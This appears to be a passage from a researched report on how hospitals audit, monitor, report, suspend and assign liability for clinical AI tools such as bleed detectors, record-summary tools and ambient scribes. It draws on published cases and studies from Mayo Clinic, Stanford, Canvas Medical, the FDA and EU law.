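To tell these hospitals apart, someone has to check outputs that the reviewers accepted. If auditors re-examined 50 randomly chosen accepted outputs at each hospital, they would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one error at Hospital B and about a 10% chance at Hospital A. A small sample can quickly reveal that a system is failing badly, though it is weak evidence that a system is safe.

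The reviewers' catch rate is harder to measure precisely, because only faulty outputs count towards it. If an audit of 300 drafts finds 15 with important errors and the doctors corrected nine of them, their catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 84%. A hospital could get a more precise estimate by planting known errors in a controlled exercise, as researchers do, if none can reach a real patient's record.

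Auditors can also use data on how people review outputs. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, an account of Stanford's record-search tool ChatEHR, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) warn that users may check less as they get used to AI-generated text. They want hospitals to monitor whether and how often users open the source documents. A reviewer who accepts 500 summaries without opening a source deserves a closer look, although some reviewers may know the patient well enough not to need the source. Comparing reviewers who see similar cases also helps. If one radiologist overrides 8% of flags and a colleague on the same rota overrides none, auditors can check a sample of both radiologists' decisions to see which were right.

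A rising agreement rate is just as ambiguous. In the NHS pilot, eight readers reviewed old chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months and accepted or rejected the AI's findings. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, where the fitted statistical model implies an increase from about 70% to 83%. The abstract describes this rise as "suggesting evolving automation bias", but the paper's analysis is more careful. Luis and colleagues had no independent reference for the X-rays, and they acknowledge that the readers might have learned when to trust the software.

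The readers whose agreement rose were trainee radiologists who fitted the task around clinical duties, while those at the other trust were mostly experienced radiographers with dedicated time. That makes growing deference plausible, but four readers at each trust are too few to separate the effects of experience, workload and chance. No individual reader's pattern crossed the limit the researchers had set for a confirmed change. A trend like this is still a good reason for a hospital to adjudicate some of the accepted X-rays.

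A click on "accept" does not always mean that someone has judged the output. At the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, staff noticed a surge in radiologists' responses to software that measures body composition. A new user who wanted the results of a kidney-stone tool had been responding to the body-composition results by mistake, because of how the screen listed them. Counting those clicks as reviews would have overstated the hospital's oversight.

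### Radiology monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic's programme is one of the few with published experience from routine care. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms that the clinic built and runs more than 10,000 times a week in total. Most of them outline organs, measure them or improve images. Systematic monitoring began in spring 2024. Automated alerts report technical failures daily, staff look at trends weekly, and each algorithm has an annual review that includes user feedback.

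All 17 algorithms have a human reviewer, but the records of those reviews vary. For four algorithms, radiologists press a button to accept the result, reject it or send it for rework. For another four, imaging specialists correct the AI's outlines before a clinician uses them. The other nine have no formal record of the reviewer's decision. For three of the outlining tools, Mayo keeps the corrected version, which is a much better reference than a button press because the team can measure how far each AI outline was from the one a person considered right.

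The team found several problems through simple counts. Weekly runs of a tool that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero because someone had changed the label on a type of MRI scan, and the routing software no longer recognised it. A prostate tool also stopped receiving scans after a change to the computer systems, and Mayo retired it because another model could do the job. Before the monitoring began, the team often heard about missing results from radiologists waiting for them.

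In one case that went through the whole audit cycle, software that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing. Specialists reported the failures one by one, and each looked unique. When the team put a year of cases together, it found that the failures clustered in very large images with thin slices, which often came from a new type of CT scanner. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to draw an outline from scratch, compared with 19 minutes to correct one made by the AI. The team stopped sending large, thin-slice images to the software and started work on a new model.

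These results are useful, but they mostly show whether the software ran. Cook and colleagues do not report what share of the outputs were wrong or how often reviewers missed an error. Missing results are easy to notice, and a hospital could copy this part of the programme cheaply, but no weekly count would show a slightly wrong kidney volume that a radiologist had accepted.

### What Stanford found in its summaries

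Stanford came closer to measuring errors in the outputs. Doctors there can ask ChatEHR questions about a patient's record, and summaries are among their most common requests. Between 9 September and 1 December 2025, users had 16,427 conversations with it. The hospital sampled 10% of these conversations, found 719 summaries, and had a second language model compare the summaries' claims with the patients' records.

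Each summary contained an average of 2.33 claims that the record did not support. Of these, 1.60 contradicted the record, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record had 3.5, and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim. A July pilot of 447 summaries had a similar average of 2.49. Staff reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found that most involved the order of events, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or mistaken inferences about the plan of care.

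The hospital would have learned much less from complaints, because only about 5% of users gave feedback and two thirds of it was positive. But the audit examined only what ChatEHR wrote, so it measured how often the summaries contained errors but not how often doctors caught them. It also checked only the claims in a summary, so it could not find important information that the summary left out.

Stanford also runs automated tasks on the same platform. One flags inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians agreed with 81% of the flags they gave feedback on. That figure does not cover suitable patients the software never flagged. For each task, staff keep a set of cases with clinician-checked answers and re-run it whenever the underlying language model changes.

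### The Hyperscribe study

The most detailed published account of repeated testing comes from a study led and funded by Canvas Medical, which makes the AI scribe Hyperscribe. Shah and colleagues at Canvas had 20 clinicians write 1,646 *rubrics*, or marking schemes, for 823 cases. Each case had two rubrics, written by different clinicians. Of the cases, 736 were excerpts from real visits by 168 patients, and the other 87 were synthetic.

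A rubric lists what a good note for that case should contain and gives each item a weight. A language model then judges how well a note satisfies each item, and the score is the weighted average. In an invented rubric for the steroid visit, the correct dose might carry 4 points out of 20. A note that gave the wrong dose, 50 mg, but was otherwise perfect would score 80%. If the clinician had left the dose out of the rubric, the same note might score close to 100%. The average is good for comparing versions of a scribe but can hide a dangerous error.

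Canvas tested seven versions of Hyperscribe and generated ten notes per case with each. The first four had median scores of 83% to 84%, despite changes to the prompts, the guardrails and the way the software processed the conversation. The fifth version used newer language models from outside companies, and the median rose to about 95%, where it stayed. Most of the improvement in the median therefore seems to have come from the new models rather than Canvas's own redesigns. A quarter of the notes from the last version still scored 80% or less.

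The clinicians spent 919 hours on this work over five months, including training. The computing cost about $25,000 in total. Once the rubrics existed, testing another version cost about $3,600 and took no more clinician time.

Canvas also analysed 107 comments that clinicians made while using Hyperscribe with patients between September and December 2025. The most common complaint, made in 42 comments, was that the software failed to produce a proper chart entry, for example by reducing a treatment plan to one sentence. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive remarks rose from 14% to 45%.

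Shah and colleagues treat this shift as evidence that their cycle of feedback, repair and testing works. The shift is encouraging, and some repairs, such as clearer rules for telling speakers apart, came before a drop in the complaints they addressed. But these figures are shares of comments, not of notes, so the errors per note could have stayed the same if frustrated users stopped commenting. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the comments came from early adopters and may over-represent the most engaged of them.

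Offline testing also differs from an audit of live notes. Canvas uses the same 823 cases for each version, so it can compare versions fairly and catch a faulty update before it reaches patients. But no doctor reads, edits or signs the test notes, so the scores cannot measure how many errors would remain after review. The cases also leave out the circumstances of a visit. Twenty-two of the 107 comments concerned the controls and workflow, such as a recording that the user could not stop while it was paused, and no rubric could have detected such problems. A clinic that buys the scribe still needs to sample its own signed notes.

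### Grading by a second model

Stanford and Canvas both used a language model to grade outputs, because having clinicians read thousands of them takes too long and costs too much. Whether the model's grades are good enough depends on what the hospital wants to learn.

Canvas first checked that the grader could apply a clinician's rubric. Each clinician picked the best and worst of several notes for a case. The rubric counted as valid only if all three scores for the best note were higher than all three for the worst. Clinicians drafted 5,797 rubrics, and slightly more than half passed. The grader was also consistent, typically giving the same note the same score twice. But a consistent grader can still be wrong, and telling the best note from the worst is easier than spotting one wrong number in a good note.

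Canvas then asked whether a language model could write the rubrics too. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared how different rubrics ranked the same ten notes, using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In the later experiments, tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and the model's, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put a pair of notes in the same order about 71% of the time.

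The model's rubrics agreed with clinicians' rubrics about as well as clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, and cost about 2 cents each instead of $29.50. In the first four experiments, clinicians had agreed more with one another than with the model. The model caught up partly because its rubrics improved and partly because clinicians' rankings became less informative. As the notes improved, most scores crowded near the top of the scale and trivial differences determined the order of the notes, an effect the paper calls "ceiling compression". The same language model also applied every rubric, including the clinicians', so none of these figures compares the model's scores with scores given by a person.

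Stanford's grader checks for unsupported claims instead of scoring overall quality. The software splits a summary into short passages, retrieves the parts of the patient's record most similar to each passage, and uses a second model to check whether they support it. A true claim can appear unsupported if the search misses the relevant page. The grader can also miss a false claim if the second model misreads a date in the same way as the model that wrote the summary.

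A hospital can correct for a grader's mistakes if it knows how often they occur. Suppose 20 of 1,000 notes are faulty, and the grader flags 80% of faulty notes but also 5% of good ones. It will flag 16 faulty notes and 49 good ones, which suggests an error rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. To recover the true rate, the hospital subtracts the false-flag rate from 6.5% and divides by the difference between the grader's two rates: (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 2%. To measure those two rates, clinicians have to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged notes, and repeat the check whenever the grader or the model being graded changes.

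Automated checks can also run while a case is still open. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), introduces an *ensemble*, or group of models, that estimates how uncertain a brain-bleed detector's result is for each scan. The radiologist receives this signal at the point of care, and the hospital can track the detector's performance without waiting for an annual review. An auditor could also use the signal to weight checks by risk, reviewing more of the uncertain scans. The auditor would still need to check a random sample of the confident ones, because the ensemble may miss the same errors as the detector.

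For large volumes of low-risk text, screening with a second model and regular human checks seems reasonable. A hospital that now reads 50 notes a year could screen all its notes this way. For doses and allergies, the second model is more useful for finding suspicious notes than for proving that the rest are safe.

### Who can afford to audit

Nearly a third of American hospitals have built generative AI into their health records, according to research cited by Shah and colleagues at Canvas. Figures on how many of these hospitals regularly re-check its outputs are harder to find, but several sources suggest that few do so thoroughly. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 published reviews. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring tools after they go into use, but contained little mature evidence from routine care and no settled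 standards for what to measure or when to act. Stanford HAI concludes that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring.

According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), most health systems do not yet have the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring. Some organisations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist responsible for each model, but a rural hospital may have no data scientist. STAT (2026), a health news outlet, reports that three full-time employees built and now maintain ChatEHR, but they belong to a 900-person IT department and can call on clinicians, postdoctoral researchers and students, support that smaller hospitals may lack.

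A clinic that produces 1,000 notes a year needs almost as large a sample as a hospital that produces 200,000. If each checks 300 notes and finds no errors, the plausible maximum error rate is about 0.8% for the clinic and 1% for the hospital, but the clinic has had to re-read 30% of its notes.

Even well-equipped projects can lose evidence. The monitoring platform in the NHS pilot kept raw data for 30 days. It deleted the second trust's data before the team tried to extract them, so two of the three planned analyses could cover only the first trust. The team's paper recommends keeping data longer and extracting them automatically. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

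Smaller hospitals could share some of the work. A *registry* collects comparable data from many sites, so 20 hospitals checking 15 scans each can together reach 300. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* cites Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology programme for monitoring how algorithms perform in real use. Pooling works best for errors that come from the software. It can hide a problem at one site, such as a badly placed microphone or a radiologist who never disagrees with the AI. Even if that hospital finds no errors in its own 15 scans, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%.

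Measuring fewer things also helps. When the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) introduced an AI scribe across its health system, it used a quick consensus process to choose an initial set of feasible measures, giving priority to matters such as safety, equity and effects on workflow (UCSF, *IMPACC Monitoring*). A small clinic could start with one measure. Each week, a nurse or pharmacist could compare the medication lists in ten randomly chosen notes with the recordings, which would cover about 500 notes in a year. If none contained a wrong dose, the true rate would probably be below 0.6%. If one note in 20 had a wrong dose, the clinic would probably find one within about six weeks.

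## Who must report, stop and answer for a harmful output?

An audit estimates how often a tool errs, but someone still has to respond each time it harms a patient. Suppose the bleed detector misses a bleed on a head CT at 3 a.m. The radiologist, working down the reordered list, opens the scan two hours later and sees the bleed. By then the patient has permanent brain damage. The hospital has to decide whom to tell and whether to keep using the software, and the patient may want compensation.

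### Five ways to report it

A nurse or radiologist usually reports the missed bleed first on the hospital's incident form, and a safety team investigates. Whether anyone outside the hospital hears about it depends on the country, the type of product and the harm.

| Route | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital incident system | Any member of staff | Harm or a near miss | Set by the hospital |
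| FDA device reporting | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to; manufacturers also report some malfunctions | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals |
| EU device law | Manufacturers | Incidents that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
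| AI Act, Article 73 | Manufacturers | For medical devices, only breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Generally 15 days |
| Voluntary confidential reporting | Hospitals and staff | Any safety event | None |

In the United States, if the hospital suspected the software had contributed to the patient's brain damage, it would have to report the injury to the manufacturer. It would also have to tell the FDA if the patient died. Physicians' offices are exempt, so a clinic would not have to report the wrong steroid dose even if its ambient scribe counted as a device.

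European device law encourages hospitals and patients to report incidents, but each country decides whether hospitals must. Manufacturers have a broader reporting duty than under American law because it covers incidents that might have caused serious harm.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but device law already covers physical injuries, so the missed bleed would not need a separate report under the AI Act. A triage tool that systematically ranked patients from one ethnic group too low might need one, but a hospital would discover the pattern by comparing many patients. *The AI Act* (2025), a commentary for radiologists, explains that a hospital that identifies a serious incident must tell the manufacturer first, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

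In practice, these duties begin with the Act's other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the product. Some guides have older dates. In the paper *The EU AI Act*, published a month before the July amendment, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) tell hospitals to be ready by August 2026. They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared.

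The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend confidential reporting, which is meant to remove one reason people don't report. Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send reports to a *patient safety organisation*, which collects them from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Lawyers generally cannot use those reports in a malpractice case. The protection does not cover the medical record, and confidential reports do not replace those the law requires. This route suits the steroid note well because a patient safety organisation can accept reports about software that no device regulator oversees.

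### Why wrong outputs rarely appear in the figures

Published counts of AI-related device reports are small compared with the number of outputs. The first systematic study of these reports, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Of the reports, 857 concerned malfunctions, 84 concerned injuries and two concerned deaths. In both death cases, the family told the manufacturer that the device was not involved. A product that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose accounted for 594 of the reports.

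Other counts use different lists of devices and different years. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports about 36 devices. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Tuoi Tre News (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026), found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern hardware faults, such as a broken cable or a faulty screen, on machines that also contain AI.

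Part of the explanation is the word "malfunction". As Babic and colleagues point out, a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease has not necessarily malfunctioned if the patient is healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it, but no individual patient's report would reveal that. The missed bleed raises the same problem, because if the manufacturer's instructions state that the detector finds 95% of bleeds, it will miss one in 20 when it works as described.

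Reviewers also catch many errors before they cause harm. A radiologist who dismisses a false flag has no injury to report, and doctors who find a triage tool useless may ignore it. When harm does occur, staff may not connect it with the software. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists this among the reasons device incidents go unreported, along with not knowing how to report and a culture of not reporting.

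Investigators often attribute a reported error to a person. A HeartFlow heart analysis wrongly came back negative for a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury but concluded that its analyst, not its software, had made the mistake. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one. These conclusions may be right, but each came from the company that makes the product.

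Occasionally a report describes wrong outputs directly. In June 2025, someone told the FDA that Sonio Detect, which helps interpret fetal ultrasound, "wrongly labels fetal structures". The report did not mention harm to a patient, and Sonio's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety problem.

Even a sharp rise in reports is hard to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and has received at least 100 since, including reports of at least ten injuries. Nobody has confirmed that the AI caused the injuries, and nobody can calculate whether the risk rose without knowing how many operations used TruDi in each period.

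Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar results. These measures would catch more problems than waiting for injuries, but they would still miss ambient scribes that are not devices. The industry is also likely to resist them. AdvaMed, the American device makers' trade association, has urged the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

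### Who can switch the software off

A radiologist can ignore the bleed detector for one patient but usually cannot turn it off for everyone. Several others can:

- The hospital can suspend the tool on its own premises, for all patients or for some.
- The manufacturer can correct or withdraw the product everywhere. In the United States this is a *recall*, even when it consists only of a software update. In Europe the manufacturer sends hospitals a *field safety notice*.
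- The regulator can restrict or ban the product, and the FDA can order a recall if the product is likely enough to cause serious harm or death.

Only the hospital can act within minutes of the 3 a.m. scan. The AI Act will require European hospitals to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think even correct use may present a risk. American hospitals mostly rely on their own policies and contracts.

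Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, made such a decision in April 2020, when its committee for clinical AI switched off Epic's sepsis model. Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever was likely to mean, and the model had begun to produce spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. A pattern of alerts that staff could see prompted the decision, and such a pattern is easier to act on than a single missed diagnosis. The Mayo Clinic imposed a narrower restriction when it stopped sending large, thin-slice scans to its artery software, and it took a year of cases to reveal that problem.

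A hospital can decide in advance what should trigger a suspension. Suppose it audits 100 notes a week and normally finds a serious error in 1% of them. By chance alone, it would find four or more such notes in one week only about once a year, so four is a reasonable threshold for pausing the scribe and investigating. Some events, such as a death to which the software may have contributed, should trigger an investigation regardless of the error rate.

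Stanford's monitoring plans already name who must act when a figure changes. Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, propose a similar design in which technical staff measure bias and a clinical committee decides how to respond. An analyst would then not have to decide whether to act on an alarming graph when doctors like the tool. The researchers have not tested the design in a hospital, and a committee that meets monthly would need to let someone act between meetings.

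Stopping the bleed detector can also harm patients, because some bleeds will then wait longer in the ordinary queue. The hospital therefore needs a fallback, such as an extra radiologist at night, before it turns the software off. If the misses come from one scanner, the hospital can suspend the software for that scanner alone.

Recalls are slower and less common. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. They had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products.

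Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 12 had a reported problem with how people used them, and 22 had no matching entry in either the FDA's database of reports or the European safety notices. A reported usage problem does not establish why the manufacturer recalled a device, so these figures do not establish the paper's conclusion that usage problems most often triggered recalls. Manufacturers seem to learn about many faults in other ways, so a hospital cannot count on incident reports to prompt a recall.

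### Rolling back a version

If an update caused the error, the hospital may be able to return to the previous version, a step called *rollback*. For an ambient scribe that began to confuse doses after an update, it would involve four tasks:

1. Stop the new version from producing notes, and save its settings and logs.
2. Restore the old version and run it on a set of test cases, because other connected software may have changed in the meantime.
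3. Use the audit record to list every note that the faulty version drafted.
4. Re-check those notes, correct the wrong ones, and tell the patients and clinicians who may have relied on them.

Only the last task protects the patient with the wrong steroid dose. Restoring the old software does not change the 50 mg in his record, and his next prescription may repeat it. If the log does not record which version drafted each note, the hospital has to check every note from the period.

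Many hospitals cannot carry out the first two tasks themselves. The manufacturer often runs the model on its own servers, updates it for all customers at once, and may no longer support the earlier version. A hospital that wants the option of a rollback therefore has to negotiate for it when buying the product. At a minimum, the contract could require notice of each update, access to the previous version for a fixed period, and a way to turn off one function without losing the rest.

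### When a clinician follows a wrong output or rejects a right one

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to show that the clinician fell below the *standard of care*, which is what a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and that this caused the injury. A clinician cannot defend a decision just by showing that they followed an AI, and disagreeing with a correct AI does not prove negligence. For a suspected brain bleed, the central question depends on what the software and the radiologist did.

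| Software | Radiologist | Likely question in court |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the bleed | Also misses it | Would a careful radiologist have seen it without a flag? |
| Flags the bleed | Rejects the flag | Was there a sound reason to reject it? |
| Flags a healthy patient | Accepts the flag, and treatment causes harm | Would a careful radiologist have recognised the false alarm? |
| Flags a healthy patient | Rejects the flag | None, because nobody was harmed |

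Simulated trials suggest that jurors are hardest on radiologists who miss or reject a correct AI finding. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time. In another, a radiologist rejected a correct AI finding of lung cancer, and the patient died. Jurors sided with the patient 78.7% of the time. In both scenarios, they did so less often when the AI had also missed the problem.

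The radiologist's mistake is the same whether or not the AI agrees, so jurors seem to treat the AI's output like a second expert's testimony. Fewer jurors found against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. This makes sense because a radiologist who rejects a flag looks less careless if the tool raises two false alarms for every real bleed. A real court would also hear from medical experts, and many claims settle before trial, so these percentages do not predict how often radiologists would lose.

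They do give radiologists a reason to practice defensively, as Bernstein warns. An unnecessary scan after a false flag rarely leads to a claim, but a radiologist who rejects a true flag may face a jury that knows the computer was right. Research by Bernstein's group also suggests that doctors who have time to double-check AI results could more easily convince jurors that they took proper care.

Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises the possibility that the standard of care will come to include AI. If most hospitals use bleed detectors, a patient could argue that a hospital without one was careless. Radiologists might then have to justify not having the software, as well as ignoring it when they do.

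Licensing boards judge conduct separately from the courts and can act even when a patient has no claim. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that physicians remain responsible when they use AI and should be ready to explain why they followed or departed from the AI's recommendation. For the steroid note, the board would want to know whether the doctor read the draft. In Texas, practitioners can also lose their licence for repeatedly failing to review AI-created records.

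### The hospital's share

A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of its employees, a rule called *vicarious liability*. The hospital can also be negligent itself if it buys a tool without checking that it suits local patients, ignores repeated complaints, or gives doctors too little time to read drafts. In the United States, many doctors who work in hospitals are not employees, so a patient may have to sue both the doctor and the hospital.

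In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson of CHAI says that health care providers are the liable party in most American states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. One possible sign of change is that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance.

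Contracts can shift the cost back to the hospital. An *indemnification clause* requires one party to cover the other's losses, so a hospital might have to reimburse the manufacturer for a claim about the manufacturer's own software. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) criticises such clauses in a liability framework it released in October. A large hospital group may be able to refuse these clauses, but a rural clinic probably has to accept the standard terms.

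### What courts have decided about manufacturers

A much-cited 2023 Alabama Supreme Court ruling, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (reproduced on Justia), concerns screening software that labelled heart tests as normal or abnormal. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Staff ran several tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software produced a report.

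The report described the ultrasound measurements of Sampson's heart as normal. One of the clinic's doctors said nobody had interpreted the actual images. Sampson's mother testified that a nurse practitioner gave him a clean bill of health. Less than three weeks later, he died of an inherited heart condition.

The ruling was mixed, although Bettelheim summarises it as a win for the developer, because its licensing agreement left medical decisions to doctors. The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise, noting that Sampson's widow had alleged negligent interpretation of the results, which was not HeartWise's responsibility, and had not alleged that the program was badly designed. But it revived her claim that HeartWise had misled her husband about what the screening could do. It also reopened the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, for procedural reasons.

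None of this settled who was to blame for the death, and the software seems to have applied fixed rules rather than machine learning. The case still shows that a patient's lawyer has to argue that the company designed the product badly or oversold it. "The doctor decides" is a good answer to a claim that someone misread a result, but a weaker one to those arguments.

Two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery are suing Acclarent in Texas over the design of TruDi. They allege that the system gave the surgeon misleading information about where the instruments were, and that a carotid artery was damaged as a result. One suit claims that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it only distributed the system. Both cases were ongoing in February 2026.

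Governments have also acted against companies over their claims to hospitals. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' conditions for staff in at least four Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about known risks.

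By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support that figure with 95% confidence. The settlement did not require proof that a false summary had harmed anyone, which made the case easier to bring than a malpractice claim. The settlement also gave patients no compensation.

### The new European rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients to claim compensation from manufacturers. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Liability under the directive is *strict*, meaning that the patient must prove that a defect in the product caused an injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

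The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so it covers ambient scribes even though most are neither medical devices nor high-risk systems. A manufacturer that controls updates can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces after sale.

Several provisions can help a patient harmed by a single output. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. For the steroid note, a disclosure order could give the patient access to the transcript and the original draft, if they still exist.

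The manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the doctor should have caught the error, which considerably weakens the "doctor decides" defence. If the AI scribe was defective and the doctor signed carelessly, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or the hospital.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a wrong output is still not automatically a defect. A court could decide that a detector with a clearly stated 5% miss rate meets this standard. Nobody knows yet how courts will treat a tool that performs as described on average but fails one patient badly. National law still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals, because the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

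### Is the reviewer the right person to blame?

In most of these systems, the clinician who reviewed the output is the easiest person to identify. Johns Hopkins University researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that people think human operators control the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They report that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

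Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA similarly objects to expecting physicians to prevent AI from harming patients when they do not control how companies build the tools or how hospitals introduce them. In one of the AMA's examples, an AI recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician cannot check what data it used. In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. It wants manufacturers to carry adequate insurance, and it wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when a tool they require causes harm.

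The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from this protection, but experiments support part of its argument. The physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty message drafts were probably not all careless. If most competent doctors would miss an error, punishing the one who happened to sign will do little to prevent the next error.

The usual reply is that a patient needs one accountable person. Someone has to explain what happened, correct the record and change the treatment, and a software company cannot do that at the bedside. If five parties share responsibility, each can blame the others. A doctor who expects to answer for a note also has a reason to read it. For some outputs, such as the steroid note, the doctor is also best able to detect the error because they heard the patient name the dose.

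That reply works less well for the colleague who had only the signed note when renewing the prescription three weeks later, or for a nurse with two minutes to respond to a sepsis alert. The AMA's own principle is that responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. Under that principle, the doctor would bear much of the responsibility for the steroid note, at least if he had time to read it, while the manufacturer and the hospital would bear much of the responsibility for a badly tested sepsis score.

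Making one person accountable also does not require making that person pay for all of the harm. A doctor can be responsible for explaining and correcting an error while the manufacturer compensates the patient, as the European directive allows. Shielding doctors from liability without making the manufacturer liable instead would be worse for patients, who could lose their claim against the doctor while a contract or disclaimer protected the manufacturer.

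The words "as intended" could also undo much of the protection the AMA wants. Manufacturers write the instructions for use, and a company that requires doctors to verify every word of every draft could argue that any doctor who missed an error had not used the product as intended. To prevent this, a law would have to require courts and licensing boards to consider whether the doctor could realistically have done the review. They could judge that from the audit record and the clinic's schedule. A doctor with 40 drafts to sign in the last half hour of the day, for example, has 45 seconds for each, which is too little to check it against the transcript.
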